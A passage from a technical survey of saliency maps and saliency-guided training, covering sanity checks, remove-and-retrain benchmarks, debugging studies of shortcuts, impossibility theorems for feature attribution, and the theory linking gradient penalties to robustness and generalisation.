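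Ross and colleagues recommend setting $\lambda_1$ without reference to accuracy, by raising it until the penalty term and the cross-entropy are about equal in size. On their data, test accuracy also peaked at this balance, and missing it by a factor of ten made little difference. When $\lambda_1$ is far too high, the cross-entropy becomes negligible and the network does no better than guessing. They arrived at $\lambda_1 = 1000$ in most experiments using this rule. Erion and colleagues used the same rule for the gene data.

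For images, Erion and colleagues chose the penalty strength that gave the smoothest maps while keeping test accuracy within 10% of the unpenalised network's. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.85. They also report results for a stricter limit of 1%, which gave smaller gains in robustness to noise. In both cases they used test accuracy to choose the strength, which studies normally avoid.

Simpson and colleagues tuned GradMask on ordinary validation accuracy, separately for each random starting point. Viviano and colleagues built validation sets in which the shortcut pointed the opposite way from training, as it did in the test sets, so they could directly measure which value of $\lambda$ removed the dependence on the shortcut. This allows a fair comparison of what each method can achieve, but someone who has only data with the shortcut intact could not tune this way and should expect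 worse results.

They searched for $\lambda$ between 0.0001 and 10 for all four methods that use it, including the Ross penalty, for which Ross and colleagues had used 1000. These values are not directly comparable, because the size of the penalty depends on the network, the number of pixels and the scale of the inputs. Still, the search may not have reached the range where the Ross penalty works. This might explain the Ross penalty's weak results in their X-ray experiments with a planted shortcut, but not any weak results from the other three methods.

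## Tests of post hoc maps on ordinarily trained models

Saliency maps from ordinarily trained models are the baseline for judging whether guided training improves a model's maps. Since 2018, researchers have used several kinds of tests to measure how informative these baseline maps are. The maps have often done poorly, but some of the tests turned out to be flawed.

### Replacing the weights with random numbers

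Replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers destroys what it learned, so a map that explains the network should change. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on Inception v3, a large photograph classifier, and on smaller networks for digits and pictures of clothing. They randomised the layers one after another, from output to input, and compared each new map with the original. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network that learned the true labels.

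Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed when the model's weights changed, and they still marked most of the digit after training on shuffled labels. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at each unit during the backward pass, which produces crisp pictures with clear outlines. An edge detector produces very similar pictures without using a model.

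Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. A bird remained recognisable in the maps after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. When they ranked pixels by signed score instead, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The formula multiplies the gradients by the input's difference from the baseline, so the input's shape appears in the map whatever the gradients are.

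Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of task can decide the outcome of a sanity check. When a digit is the only object in a picture, even a random network's map may mark it, so a similar map from a trained network is not evidence against the method. They built tasks in which the correct map had to look different. In one, each picture contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle. One network had to identify the digit, and another had to identify the added shape. Guided backpropagation marked the relevant object for each network, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. The evidence consists of example maps, but they show that the method can respond to what a network has learned.

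Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems. First, the test counts low similarity between the maps as success, and pure noise has very low similarity to anything. Gradient maps are noisy, which may partly explain why they pass. Second, randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones unchanged. If the lower layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the output cannot depend on it, whatever the weights above, so a faithful map should leave the lake unmarked both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues also compared the methods by covering parts of the image and recording the output. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the gradient and integrated gradients in this comparison, whereas the randomisation test had ranked it below them.

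The test is still useful for rejecting a method that ignores the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls passing it necessary but not sufficient. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that, of the methods it tried, all those with an unmodified backward pass respond to randomised weights, including a version of SHAP. Most guided training uses the plain gradient, so it is not affected by the failure to respond to weights.

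### Removing pixels and training again

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much unfamiliar-looking images distort the deletion test. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, a standard network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A network trained from scratch on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the original drop therefore came from the images' unfamiliar look rather than from lost information.

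Their benchmark, ROAR (remove and retrain), computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, trains five new networks on the modified images, and averages their accuracy. If a map finds the important pixels, removing them should lower accuracy more than removing random ones. The table gives the accuracy on bird and food photographs with 90% of the pixels removed.

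| Pixels removed first | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|
| None removed | 66.65% | 84.54% |
| Random | 38.12% | 68.37% |
| Edge filter | 44.33% | 69.58% |
| Gradient | 56.08% | 78.36% |
| Integrated gradients | 60.30% | 80.87% |
| Guided backpropagation | 59.76% | 75.69% |
| SmoothGrad on gradients | 65.02% | 83.14% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared on gradients | 12.40% | 8.34% |
| VarGrad on gradients | 9.23% | 15.69% |

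The three basic methods also did worse than random removal on ImageNet, at 66.75% for the gradient, 68.20% for integrated gradients and 70.38% for guided backpropagation. Only SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares each noisy map before averaging, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the noisy maps, did much better than random removal.

Hooker and colleagues found that the basic methods did worse than random when they ranked pixels by signed score, which counts a pixel with a strongly negative gradient as one of the least important. When they squared the scores, which gives the same ranking as taking absolute values, the basic methods did slightly better than random. This second result is still weak, but it is the one that applies to the maps people normally look at, because gradient maps usually ignore the sign.

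ROAR also tests a different network from the one that produced the map. In the earlier example with two weights, a model with weights $(3, 0)$ depends only on $x_1$, and a faithful map gives $x_1$ all the saliency. A model retrained without $x_1$ reaches the same accuracy from $x_2$, so the faithful map would appear worthless. Hooker and colleagues recognise that redundant features can hide a drop in accuracy, so they remove pixels in several steps. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the new network can also use the positions of missing pixels as cues.

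ROAR scores also depend on the shape of the removed regions. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Removing up to 70% of the pixels by integrated gradients or a version of SHAP did not lower accuracy, while Grad-CAM did well. The paper's own method matched Grad-CAM once its maps were smoothed. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found on three datasets that processing a map without using the model or the data often improves its ROAR score, even though this cannot add information about the model. Blurry maps do best, probably because a network can fill in scattered missing pixels from their neighbours but not a whole missing part such as a head. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, which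 may explain part of the large advantage of these two methods.

### Finding a shortcut nobody mentioned

Neither test shows whether a map would help someone find a fault in a model. To test this, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, gave a network a known fault by training it on images that showed every bird against sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The network could tell sky alone from bamboo alone with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds.

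Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps from all 15 methods they tried reflected the network's reliance on the background. They compared each map with a mask of the background, weighted by the map the same method gave for the background without an animal. The structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and near 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.78 to 0.98. The same methods did not help detect wrong training labels. When 10% of the labels were wrong, the map for a mislabelled image looked much like the map from a network trained with the correct label, with an SSIM between 0.73 and 0.99.

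They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw images, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model. The median ratings for a sound model were 4 with gradient maps, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients. The corresponding ratings for the model that relied on backgrounds were 2, 2 and 3. Most people noticed that this model's maps did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it. They rejected the other faulty models more firmly, mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong. The researchers note that people may rely more on maps when they cannot check the answers themselves.

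The researchers in that experiment knew where to look. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined the case where the user does not. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and linked one class to a shortcut, which was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if adding the shortcut to images from other classes switched more than 85% of the predictions to the linked class, and as sound if it switched fewer than 10%. The table shows three of their SSIM comparisons for the tag.

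| Comparison | Hands, gradient | Hands, guided backprop. | Dogs, gradient | Dogs, guided backprop. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network's map of a tagged image, against a mask of the tag | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Sound network's map of a tagged image, against the same mask | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Faulty and sound networks' maps of an untagged image | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.64 |

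In the first row, the user suspects the tag and picks images that contain it, and the maps do mark the tag. The second row shows the risk of false alarms. On the dog photographs, the gradient map of a network that ignored the tag matched the tag's mask slightly better than the map of the network that relied on it. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a network relies on it, unless someone also checks whether changing the tag changes the prediction. All the methods did poorly on the blurred background, even when the user knew about it.

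The last row covers a user who does not know about the tag and has only clean images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this user, but their results support this less clearly than they imply. Their rule of thumb treats an SSIM between 0.2 and 0.4 as weak similarity, and three of the four methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42 across the three datasets, so the maps of the two networks did differ. It is unknown whether anyone would find the difference suspicious. Failing to mark a tag that is not in the image is also not a flaw in a map.

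A study with 200 participants, again using dog breeds, examined how explanations affect people's ratings of a faulty model. Without any explanation, the median rating was 4 out of 5. With SmoothGrad maps it was 3, whether or not people had been warned about possible shortcuts. The maps seem to have made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. The median fell to 2 only in the group that had the warning and used TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user names, such as "hospital tag".

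*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some post hoc methods may detect unknown shortcuts. It proposes a score that applies to every type of explanation. Adebayo and colleagues cite two other user studies with modest results. In Alqaraawi and others (2020), maps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but were of limited use for predicting its output on new images. In Nguyen and others (2021), maps helped no more than showing people similar training images.

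### What some scores cannot reveal

The experiments do not show whether a better saliency method would succeed. The main theorem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) establishes a limit for any method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone. SHAP and integrated gradients, two of the most popular methods, have both properties, as do the expected gradients that Erion and colleagues use in training.

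A model with one feature is enough to see the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the input be $x = 1$. Completeness then fixes the score at $f(1) - f(0)$, whatever the function does in between. Consider three models:

- $f(x) = x$, which is rising at the input.
- $f(x) = \min(2x, 1)$, which has been flat since $x = 0.5$.
- A function that climbs from 0 to 2 at $x = 0.5$ and then falls in a straight line, passing through 1 at the input.

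All three get a score of 1, so someone who sees only the score cannot tell whether a small increase in $x$ would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged.

The theorem extends this to many features and any pair of local behaviours that a user might want to tell apart. Suppose the user decides from the score whether the output depends on a feature near the input. Call the chance of correctly detecting dependence the sensitivity, and the chance of correctly finding none the specificity, each for the least favourable model. Then

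$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1,$$

which tossing a coin also achieves. The result applies to deciding whether a model uses a suspected shortcut, and to recourse, for example whether a loan applicant should raise or lower some figure to improve the prediction. It needs two assumptions. The baseline must lie at least partly outside the range of changes the user cares about, and the model must come from a class rich enough to contain simple piecewise linear functions, as ordinary neural networks do.

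This is a worst case over all such models, and training might produce only well-behaved ones. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the scores predicted the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. On the tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. On images, every method performed close to chance. The image features were single pixels, however, and people rarely read a saliency map one pixel at a time.

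The theorem does not apply to the gradient, because the gradient describes the model right at the input. It gives the correct answer for small enough changes but can fail for larger ones. On the flat part of Sundararajan and colleagues' function, the gradient gives the correct answer for small changes and the wrong one for setting $x$ to 0, while integrated gradients do the opposite. Whether a map is faithful therefore depends on which change the user has in mind. For a specific question, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest changing the feature many times and observing the output. In their example, with ten pixels of a watermark and a model whose output cannot change too steeply, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect dependence more than 90% of the time with no false alarms.

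*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated and equally good models rank them differently. For example, a faithful map has to change between the two-weight models $(1, 2)$ and $(3, 0)$. Averaging the maps would make them stable but unfaithful to both models.

### Transformers and language models

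Most of these experiments used convolutional networks. The maps have not been more reliable on vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and compute how much each patch should influence the others. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compares methods on both kinds of network. For the plain gradient, all eight reported correlations between the scores of removed features and the change in output lie between −0.03 and 0.05. Stability varies greatly with the architecture. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, has an instability score of 0.19 on a convolutional network and 17.18 on one transformer, but is as stable as Grad-CAM on another transformer. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) found that maps from larger models do not consistently locate the object better.

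Correlations near zero may reflect a fault in the test rather than uninformative maps. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) reports that common tests that alter pixels often fail to separate real maps from random ones. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) reports better results for transformers. It runs the deletion test in both orders on the 196 patches of an image, and subtracts the area under the highest-first curve from the area under the lowest-first curve. A random order would score about 0. On ImageNet, four methods scored between 0.27 and 0.38, and the paper's own method scored highest. The networks were not retrained, so their unfamiliarity with images that have missing patches may affect the exact values, but the order of removal clearly mattered.

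For language models, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested SHAP scores for 116 internal features rather than for input words. A sparse autoencoder had extracted these features from the model's activations. The researchers steered the model along each feature and recorded the effect. The scores' correlation with the size of the effect was 0.26 and 0.28 in the two parts of the study, and their correlation with its direction was not distinguishable from zero. This is consistent with Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem that a positive score does not imply that increasing the feature raises the output.

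### The method's share and the model's share

Post hoc maps have exposed real faults by highlighting the grey square, the snow behind the wolves and the faces in the pictures of nurses. Adebayo and colleagues recommend maps for confirming a suspicion about a visible shortcut. To do this, a user can choose images that contain the suspected cue and compute the map for the class linked to it. A method that does badly on one test can also do well on others. Guided backpropagation fails the original randomisation test but passes on Yona and Greenfeld's tasks. It also marked the planted tag more accurately than the other methods did, though it raised the most false alarms on the hand X-rays.

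Whether guided training can fix a fault in a saliency map depends on whether the fault comes from the method or the model. Integrated gradients show the outline of the input because the formula multiplies by the input, and a new training loss does not change the formula. But noise in a gradient map can accurately reflect a model's fluctuating output, and a smoother network would have a cleaner map. As evidence that faults can come from the model, Adebayo and colleagues cite Shah and others (2021), who found that the gradients of ordinarily trained networks do not mark the features the networks rely on, while those of adversarially trained networks do. The method was the same in both cases, so the difference came from training. Similarly, Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that gradients worked better on tables than on images because the networks trained on tables had learned simpler functions.

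Training can remove only the flaws in a saliency map that come from the model. Measuring them requires computing maps with the same method on the same images for an ordinary and a guided network, and comparing each map with a random ranking on its own network. An improvement over the ordinary network counts in favour of the training only if the map also predicts how the network's output changes when the input changes, since a map can become cleaner without becoming more faithful.

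## Theory: when changing the map changes the model

Ross and colleagues give the basic argument for saliency-guided training: if explanations faithfully describe how a model behaves, then making the explanations match what people know about a task should make the behaviour match it too. For the digits with grey squares, the argument needs four premises:

1. The saliency map shows what the model uses, so a score of zero on the square means that the output does not depend on the square.
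2. Training with the penalty does bring the scores on the square close to zero.
3. Scores that are zero on the training images are also zero on other images.
4. The unwanted cue occupies a region that someone can mark.

If any of these is false, the penalty can be tiny while the model still uses its shortcut.

A linear model with a correct mask meets all four. In the two-weight model from earlier, with $z = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, the derivative of $z$ with respect to the shortcut $x_2$ is $w_2$ at every input, so making it zero removes the shortcut's effect everywhere. *Learning with Explanation Constraints* (2023) shows that guidance can also reduce the number of examples needed here. The usual bound on the Rademacher complexity of linear models, a measure of how easily they fit random labels, is $B/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ examples and weights of length at most $B$. If training keeps the gradient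 within a small tolerance $\tau$ of a good model's gradient, the bound is multiplied by about $\tau$. With $\tau = 0.1$, it falls as much as it would with 100 times as many examples. But a linear model's gradient is its list of weights, so anyone who can state this constraint nearly knows the answer already, which is much more information than an annotation mask contains.

### What a small gradient guarantees

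For deep networks, the firmest theoretical result in favour of gradient penalties concerns small changes to the input. Suppose an attacker may change each pixel of an image $x$ by at most $\epsilon$ and tries to raise the loss $L$ as far as possible. For a small change $\delta$, the loss is nearly linear:

$$L(x + \delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i, \qquad g_i = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}$$

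The attacker can maximise each term separately, by setting $\delta_i$ to $+\epsilon$ where $g_i$ is positive and to $-\epsilon$ where it is negative. Pixel $i$ then adds $\epsilon |g_i|$ to the loss, so the worst increase is

$$\epsilon \sum_i |g_i| = \epsilon \left\| \nabla_x L \right\|_1$$

The sum of absolute values is called the L1 norm. For a gradient of $(0.5, -0.2, 0.1)$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the worst change is $(0.1, -0.1, 0.1)$, which raises the loss by 0.08. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) prove a general version of this result in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. For example, if the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the change, the Euclidean length of the gradient replaces the L1 norm.

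The formula also explains how changes too small to see can raise the loss so much. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the average size of $g_i$ is only 0.001 and $\epsilon$ is 4/255, the loss can rise by up to about 2.4, which cuts the probability of the correct class to about a tenth of its original value. Changes of the same size with random signs would mostly cancel out and typically move the loss by about 0.006.

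Shrinking the gradient therefore makes a model more robust to small changes. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that it is also closely related to adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images. Averaging the loss on the original image and on the attacked one gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[ L(x) + L(x + \delta) \right] \approx L(x) + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2} \left\| \nabla_x L \right\|_1$$

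which is the ordinary loss plus a gradient penalty. Double backpropagation corresponds in the same way to training on attacks with limited Euclidean length. Measurements on trained networks fit this picture. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, found an average L1 norm of 3,892 for an ordinarily trained vision transformer and 37 for an adversarially trained one with the same architecture.

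The derivation also works with an annotation mask. If only the marked pixels can change, only their gradients enter the sum, so small gradients limit how much a small change to those pixels can raise the loss.

However, shortcuts rarely differ by only a small amount between classes. In the digit data, the shade of the square is $255 - 25y$ for digit $y$, so it is 180 for a 3 and 80 for a 7. That difference is 100 grey levels, while the attack above is limited to 4. A linear approximation around a shade of 180 may not hold at 80.

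A small gradient may be misleading even for small changes to the input. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) notes that several earlier defences based on keeping gradients small turned out to suffer from gradient obfuscation. An attacker can then no longer use the gradient as a guide, but the network may still be vulnerable to attacks that find a direction in some other way.

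### Robust models and image-like maps

Saliency maps of adversarially trained networks often look more like the input image than those of ordinary networks do. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, offer an explanation. They define the robustness $\rho(x)$ of a classifier at an image $x$ as the Euclidean distance to the nearest point that it classifies differently. For a linear classifier with two classes, which looks only at the sign of the score $\Psi(x) = \langle x, z \rangle = \sum_i x_i z_i$, this distance is

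$$\rho(x) = \frac{|\langle x, z \rangle|}{\|z\|} = \|x\| \, |\cos \delta|$$

where $\delta$ is the angle between the image and the weights $z$. The gradient of the score is $z$, so $z$ is also the saliency map. They then define the alignment of map and image as

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|\langle x, \nabla \Psi(x) \rangle|}{\|\nabla \Psi(x)\|}$$

For the linear classifier, $\alpha$ and $\rho$ are equal. Among images of the same length, those farther from the decision boundary have a smaller angle between the map and the image (or its negative), so the map looks more like the image.

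A constant $b$ in the score weakens this relation to $\rho(x) \le \alpha(x) + |b|/\|z\|$. Deep networks have many such constants, called biases, and the networks' gradients vary with the input. For networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, Etmann and colleagues split each score into $\langle x, \nabla \Psi(x) \rangle$ and a remainder that comes from the biases. Without biases, a version of the equality still holds if the score is replaced by the difference between the scores of the predicted class and its closest competing class, and the distance is estimated by treating the network as linear around the image.

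The test of this relation between alignment and robustness used networks trained with double backpropagation at many penalty strengths. On ImageNet photographs, networks with higher median robustness also had higher median alignment. On handwritten digits, median alignment rose with median robustness at first and then levelled off. Within a single network, the more robust digit images also had better-aligned maps, but ImageNet images showed no visible correlation between the two. The theory helps to explain why robust networks tend to have image-like maps, but an image-like map for one photograph is weak evidence that the prediction for that photograph is robust.

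Changing a network's saliency map may also affect its robustness. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that training a network to concentrate its gradients on image edges made it more robust to attacks, even though the penalty did not restrict the gradients' size.

A model that relies mainly on a shortcut can be both more robust to small changes and better aligned than one that ignores it. In the two-weight model at the positive example $(1, 1)$, weights $(3, 0)$ ignore the shortcut, and the distance to the decision boundary is 1. Weights $(1, 2)$ rely mainly on the shortcut, and the distance is $3/\sqrt{5}$, about 1.34. The alignments equal these distances, so the shortcut model does better on both measures. Spreading the weight over two cues makes it harder for a small change to flip the prediction, as long as both cues keep working. But if the attacker's limit applies to each feature separately,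 the two models are equally robust.

### Low scores on features that matter

A saliency map can fail to show what a model uses because of the network's last step, which converts scores into probabilities. Consider a model that uses only the shortcut and outputs the probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-k x_2})$. The derivative of $p$ with respect to $x_2$ is $k\,p(1 - p)$. At $x_2 = 1$ it is 0.21 for $k = 2$ and 0.00045 for $k = 10$. Yet the model with $k = 10$ relies more on the shortcut, since changing $x_2$ from 1 to −1 lowers its probability from nearly 1 to nearly 0, compared with a drop from 0.88 to 0.12 for $k = 2$.

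This is called saturation. The probability is already so close to 1 that a small change in the input hardly changes it. A penalty on the probability's gradient can therefore raise $k$ when it is meant to lower it. The gradient at $x_2 = 1$ is largest when $k$ is about 1.54, so from $k = 2$ a training step that lowers the penalty raises $k$. Ordinary training also raises $k$ as long as the shortcut predicts the label.

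Taking the gradient of the logits, the scores that the softmax function converts to probabilities, could avoid this kind of saturation. But in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out a different problem. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged but can change each logit's gradient arbitrarily.

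Take two classes with logits $(3x_1, 0)$. The probability of the first class depends on $3x_1$, and $x_2$ plays no part. Now add $5x_2 - 3x_1$ to both logits, which gives

$$(5x_2,\; 5x_2 - 3x_1)$$

The difference is still $3x_1$, so every prediction is the same as before, but the gradient of the first logit has changed from $(3, 0)$ to $(0, 5)$. A saliency map of that logit now highlights only $x_2$, which has no effect on the predictions, instead of only $x_1$.

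The same trick can keep a penalty from detecting a shortcut. With weights $(1, 2)$ the logits are $(x_1 + 2x_2, 0)$. Subtracting $2x_2$ from both gives $(x_1, -2x_2)$. The first logit no longer depends on $x_2$, so a penalty on its gradient with respect to $x_2$ is zero, but the predictions depend on $x_2$, the shortcut, as much as before. Training can make this change by adjusting the weights of the last layer. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) notes that two training runs could also, by chance, produce the same outputs with very different logit gradients.

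The failures a gradient map can have therefore depend on which output is differentiated. The table gives the size of the gradient with respect to $x_2$ at $x_2 = 1$ for the logits $(k x_2, 0)$.

| Gradient of | $k = 2$ | $k = 10$ | Changes if one adds the same function to all logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First logit | 2 | 10 | yes |
| Probability of the first class | 0.21 | 0.00045 | no |
| Cross-entropy loss | 0.24 | 0.00045 | no |
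| Sum of the log-probabilities | 1.52 | 10.0 | no |
| Difference between the logits | 2 | 10 | no |

The Ross penalty uses the sum of the log-probabilities, and GradMask's contrast version uses the difference between the logits, so both avoid the two problems. This may partly explain why log-probabilities worked best for Ross and colleagues. Simonyan and colleagues' original map and Grad-CAM use a single class score, so the logit shift can affect them. It can also affect GradMask's simpler loss, which penalises only the "unhealthy" output.

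The logit shift cannot affect the loss gradient, but other changes can alter it greatly while barely changing the loss. Srinivas and Fleuret add a small, high-frequency wave, $\epsilon \sin(mx)$, to the loss. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its slope can change by as much as 10. They also note that on examples the model classifies with high confidence, the loss gradient is so close to zero that random noise from training can dominate it. Researchers have also built models whose maps mislead people about what the models use.

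Logit gradients often highlight sensible regions, even if they need not reflect the predictions. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesize that this is because the logits also form an implicit model of what images of each class look like, which ordinary training happens to make fairly accurate. A map could then mark the bird in a photograph because birds look like that, whether or not the classifier needs the bird to tell the classes apart. Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid logit gradients where possible.

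Faithfulness also seems to matter in practice. In an experiment on visual question answering, Ying and colleagues found that predictions were more accurate when the maps were plausible and faithful, but not when they were only plausible. Quintin concludes that the quality of the saliency method is the main bottleneck for this kind of training.

### Whether training reaches the target

Gradient descent may be unable to lower the gradient penalty without severely reducing the model's accuracy. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared a standard 50-layer image network with copies that used smooth functions in place of ReLU units. After brief fine-tuning, they trained all versions on ImageNet with the same strong gradient penalty. The ReLU network ended with 16.9% accuracy on clean images, while networks with two kinds of smooth unit reached 60.3% and 61.8%. The ReLU network reached 59.5% with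 adversarial training, so its low accuracy came from combining ReLU units with the gradient penalty.

The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 when its input crosses zero, so the input gradient of a ReLU network jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. A training step uses the derivative of the penalty, which contains no information about these jumps, so the penalty may rise even when its derivative implies a fall. Even with smooth units, the researchers needed an optimiser that adapts its step sizes and a very low initial learning rate. Ross and colleagues successfully trained ReLU networks with their penalty, but these networks had only two small hidden layers, and the penalty covered only marked regions.

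Training can also lower the saliency scores in the marked region simply by lowering them everywhere, as Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) point out in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*. They trained networks on images of a digit next to a decoy that revealed the label. With the gradient penalty, the median size of the gradient in the decoy region was only 0.0023, but this was still 0.26 times the gradient in the rest of the image. A network trained to classify correctly for all values of the decoy pixels within a range had a far larger gradient on the decoy, 6.7, but this was only 0.05 times the gradient elsewhere. The first network therefore did much better on the penalty, although it favoured the digit over the decoy less strongly.

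### From training images to other images

A penalty at the training images constrains the slope only at those points. Suppose the shortcut $x_2$ is always 1 or −1 in training, and the model's logit is

$$z = \tfrac{3}{2}\left( 3x_2 - x_2^3 \right)$$

At $x_2 = 1$ the logit is 3, at $x_2 = -1$ it is −3, and the slope is zero at both points. All the gradients in the table above and the Ross penalty would be zero, even though the prediction depends only on the shortcut. A digit classifier could do the same with a staircase function that is flat at each of the ten shades in the training data and steep in between.

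Such a function has to bend sharply. If the slope can change at a rate of at most $C$, the output can change by at most $C D^2 / 4$ between two zero-slope points a distance $D$ apart. Going from −3 to 3 over a distance of 2 therefore requires a $C$ of at least 6. A zero gradient at the training points is good evidence about nearby inputs only if the model is smooth.

Heo and colleagues prove a related result for Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. They consider a regression with two features, one of them a shortcut, and require the slope along the shortcut to be zero at every training point. The fitted function still changes with the shortcut, and this effect shrinks only if the functions are very smooth to begin with. The proof does not cover neural networks, so they also trained a small one on points in a plane. The gradient penalty made the decision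 boundary vertical near the training points, but the boundary curved between them. It straightened when they added a strong penalty on the size of all weights.

But a general penalty on the weights makes the model smoother in every direction, including along the features it ought to use. Evidence also suggests that, in practice, trained networks are often not smooth enough. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues observed that during training, the average gradient norm fell on the training images but rose on the test images.

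Several methods therefore also look at the model away from the training points. The expected gradients of Erion and colleagues would catch the cubic function, because a mixture of a positive and a negative example often lies on the steep part. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, penalise the largest gradient in a neighbourhood of each training image:

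$$\lambda \max_{\|\xi\| \le \epsilon} \left\| m \odot \nabla_x f(x + m \odot \xi) \right\|_2$$

The mask $m$ is 1 for irrelevant features and $\odot$ is entrywise multiplication, so only irrelevant features vary. For the cubic function at $x_2 = 1$ with $\epsilon = 0.5$, the search finds a slope of about 3.4 at $x_2 = 0.5$, while the ordinary penalty finds zero.

If this maximum is $G$, changing the marked features by a distance of up to $\epsilon$ can change the output by at most $G\epsilon$, because the slope along the way never exceeds $G$. Ghitu and colleagues derive a slightly looser bound, $G\epsilon(1 + \epsilon/2)$, using an expansion that includes curvature. Their derivation assumes that a limit on the gradient also limits the curvature, which is false because a tiny, rapid wave can have a small gradient and large curvature. The simpler argument doesn't need this assumption, so their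 conclusion still holds.

The guarantee holds only for changes up to $\epsilon$, which has to be large enough to cover the change that will occur in use. Finding the exact maximum is also impractical for a deep network, so Ghitu and colleagues approximate it by random sampling, by gradient search or by computing an upper bound. The first two can miss the steepest point, while the upper bound is safe but can be much too high.

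Heo and colleagues train the network to keep its loss low when the marked pixels change, without using a saliency map. This controls the dependence on those pixels directly, but becomes harder as their number grows. In their example, $D$ irrelevant features each equal the label, and one real feature equals the label plus noise of variance $1/K$. Training a linear model with random noise on the irrelevant features gives the real one a weight of $K/(K + D)$. For $K = 10$, the weight is 0.5 with 10 irrelevant features and 0.1 with 90, because averaging many irrelevant features cancels the noise added to them. Heo and colleagues therefore recommend combining such training with a gradient penalty.

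### Cues that a mask cannot isolate

Ross's 2018 thesis opens with two stories about learning from examples. In one, a boy concludes that sports cars are red cars because every one his father pointed out was red. In the other, which is apocryphal, the army trains a network to find tanks in photographs, but the network learns to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. An annotation mask would not help in either case, because the red is on the car, inside any outline an annotator would draw, and the weather affects every pixel.

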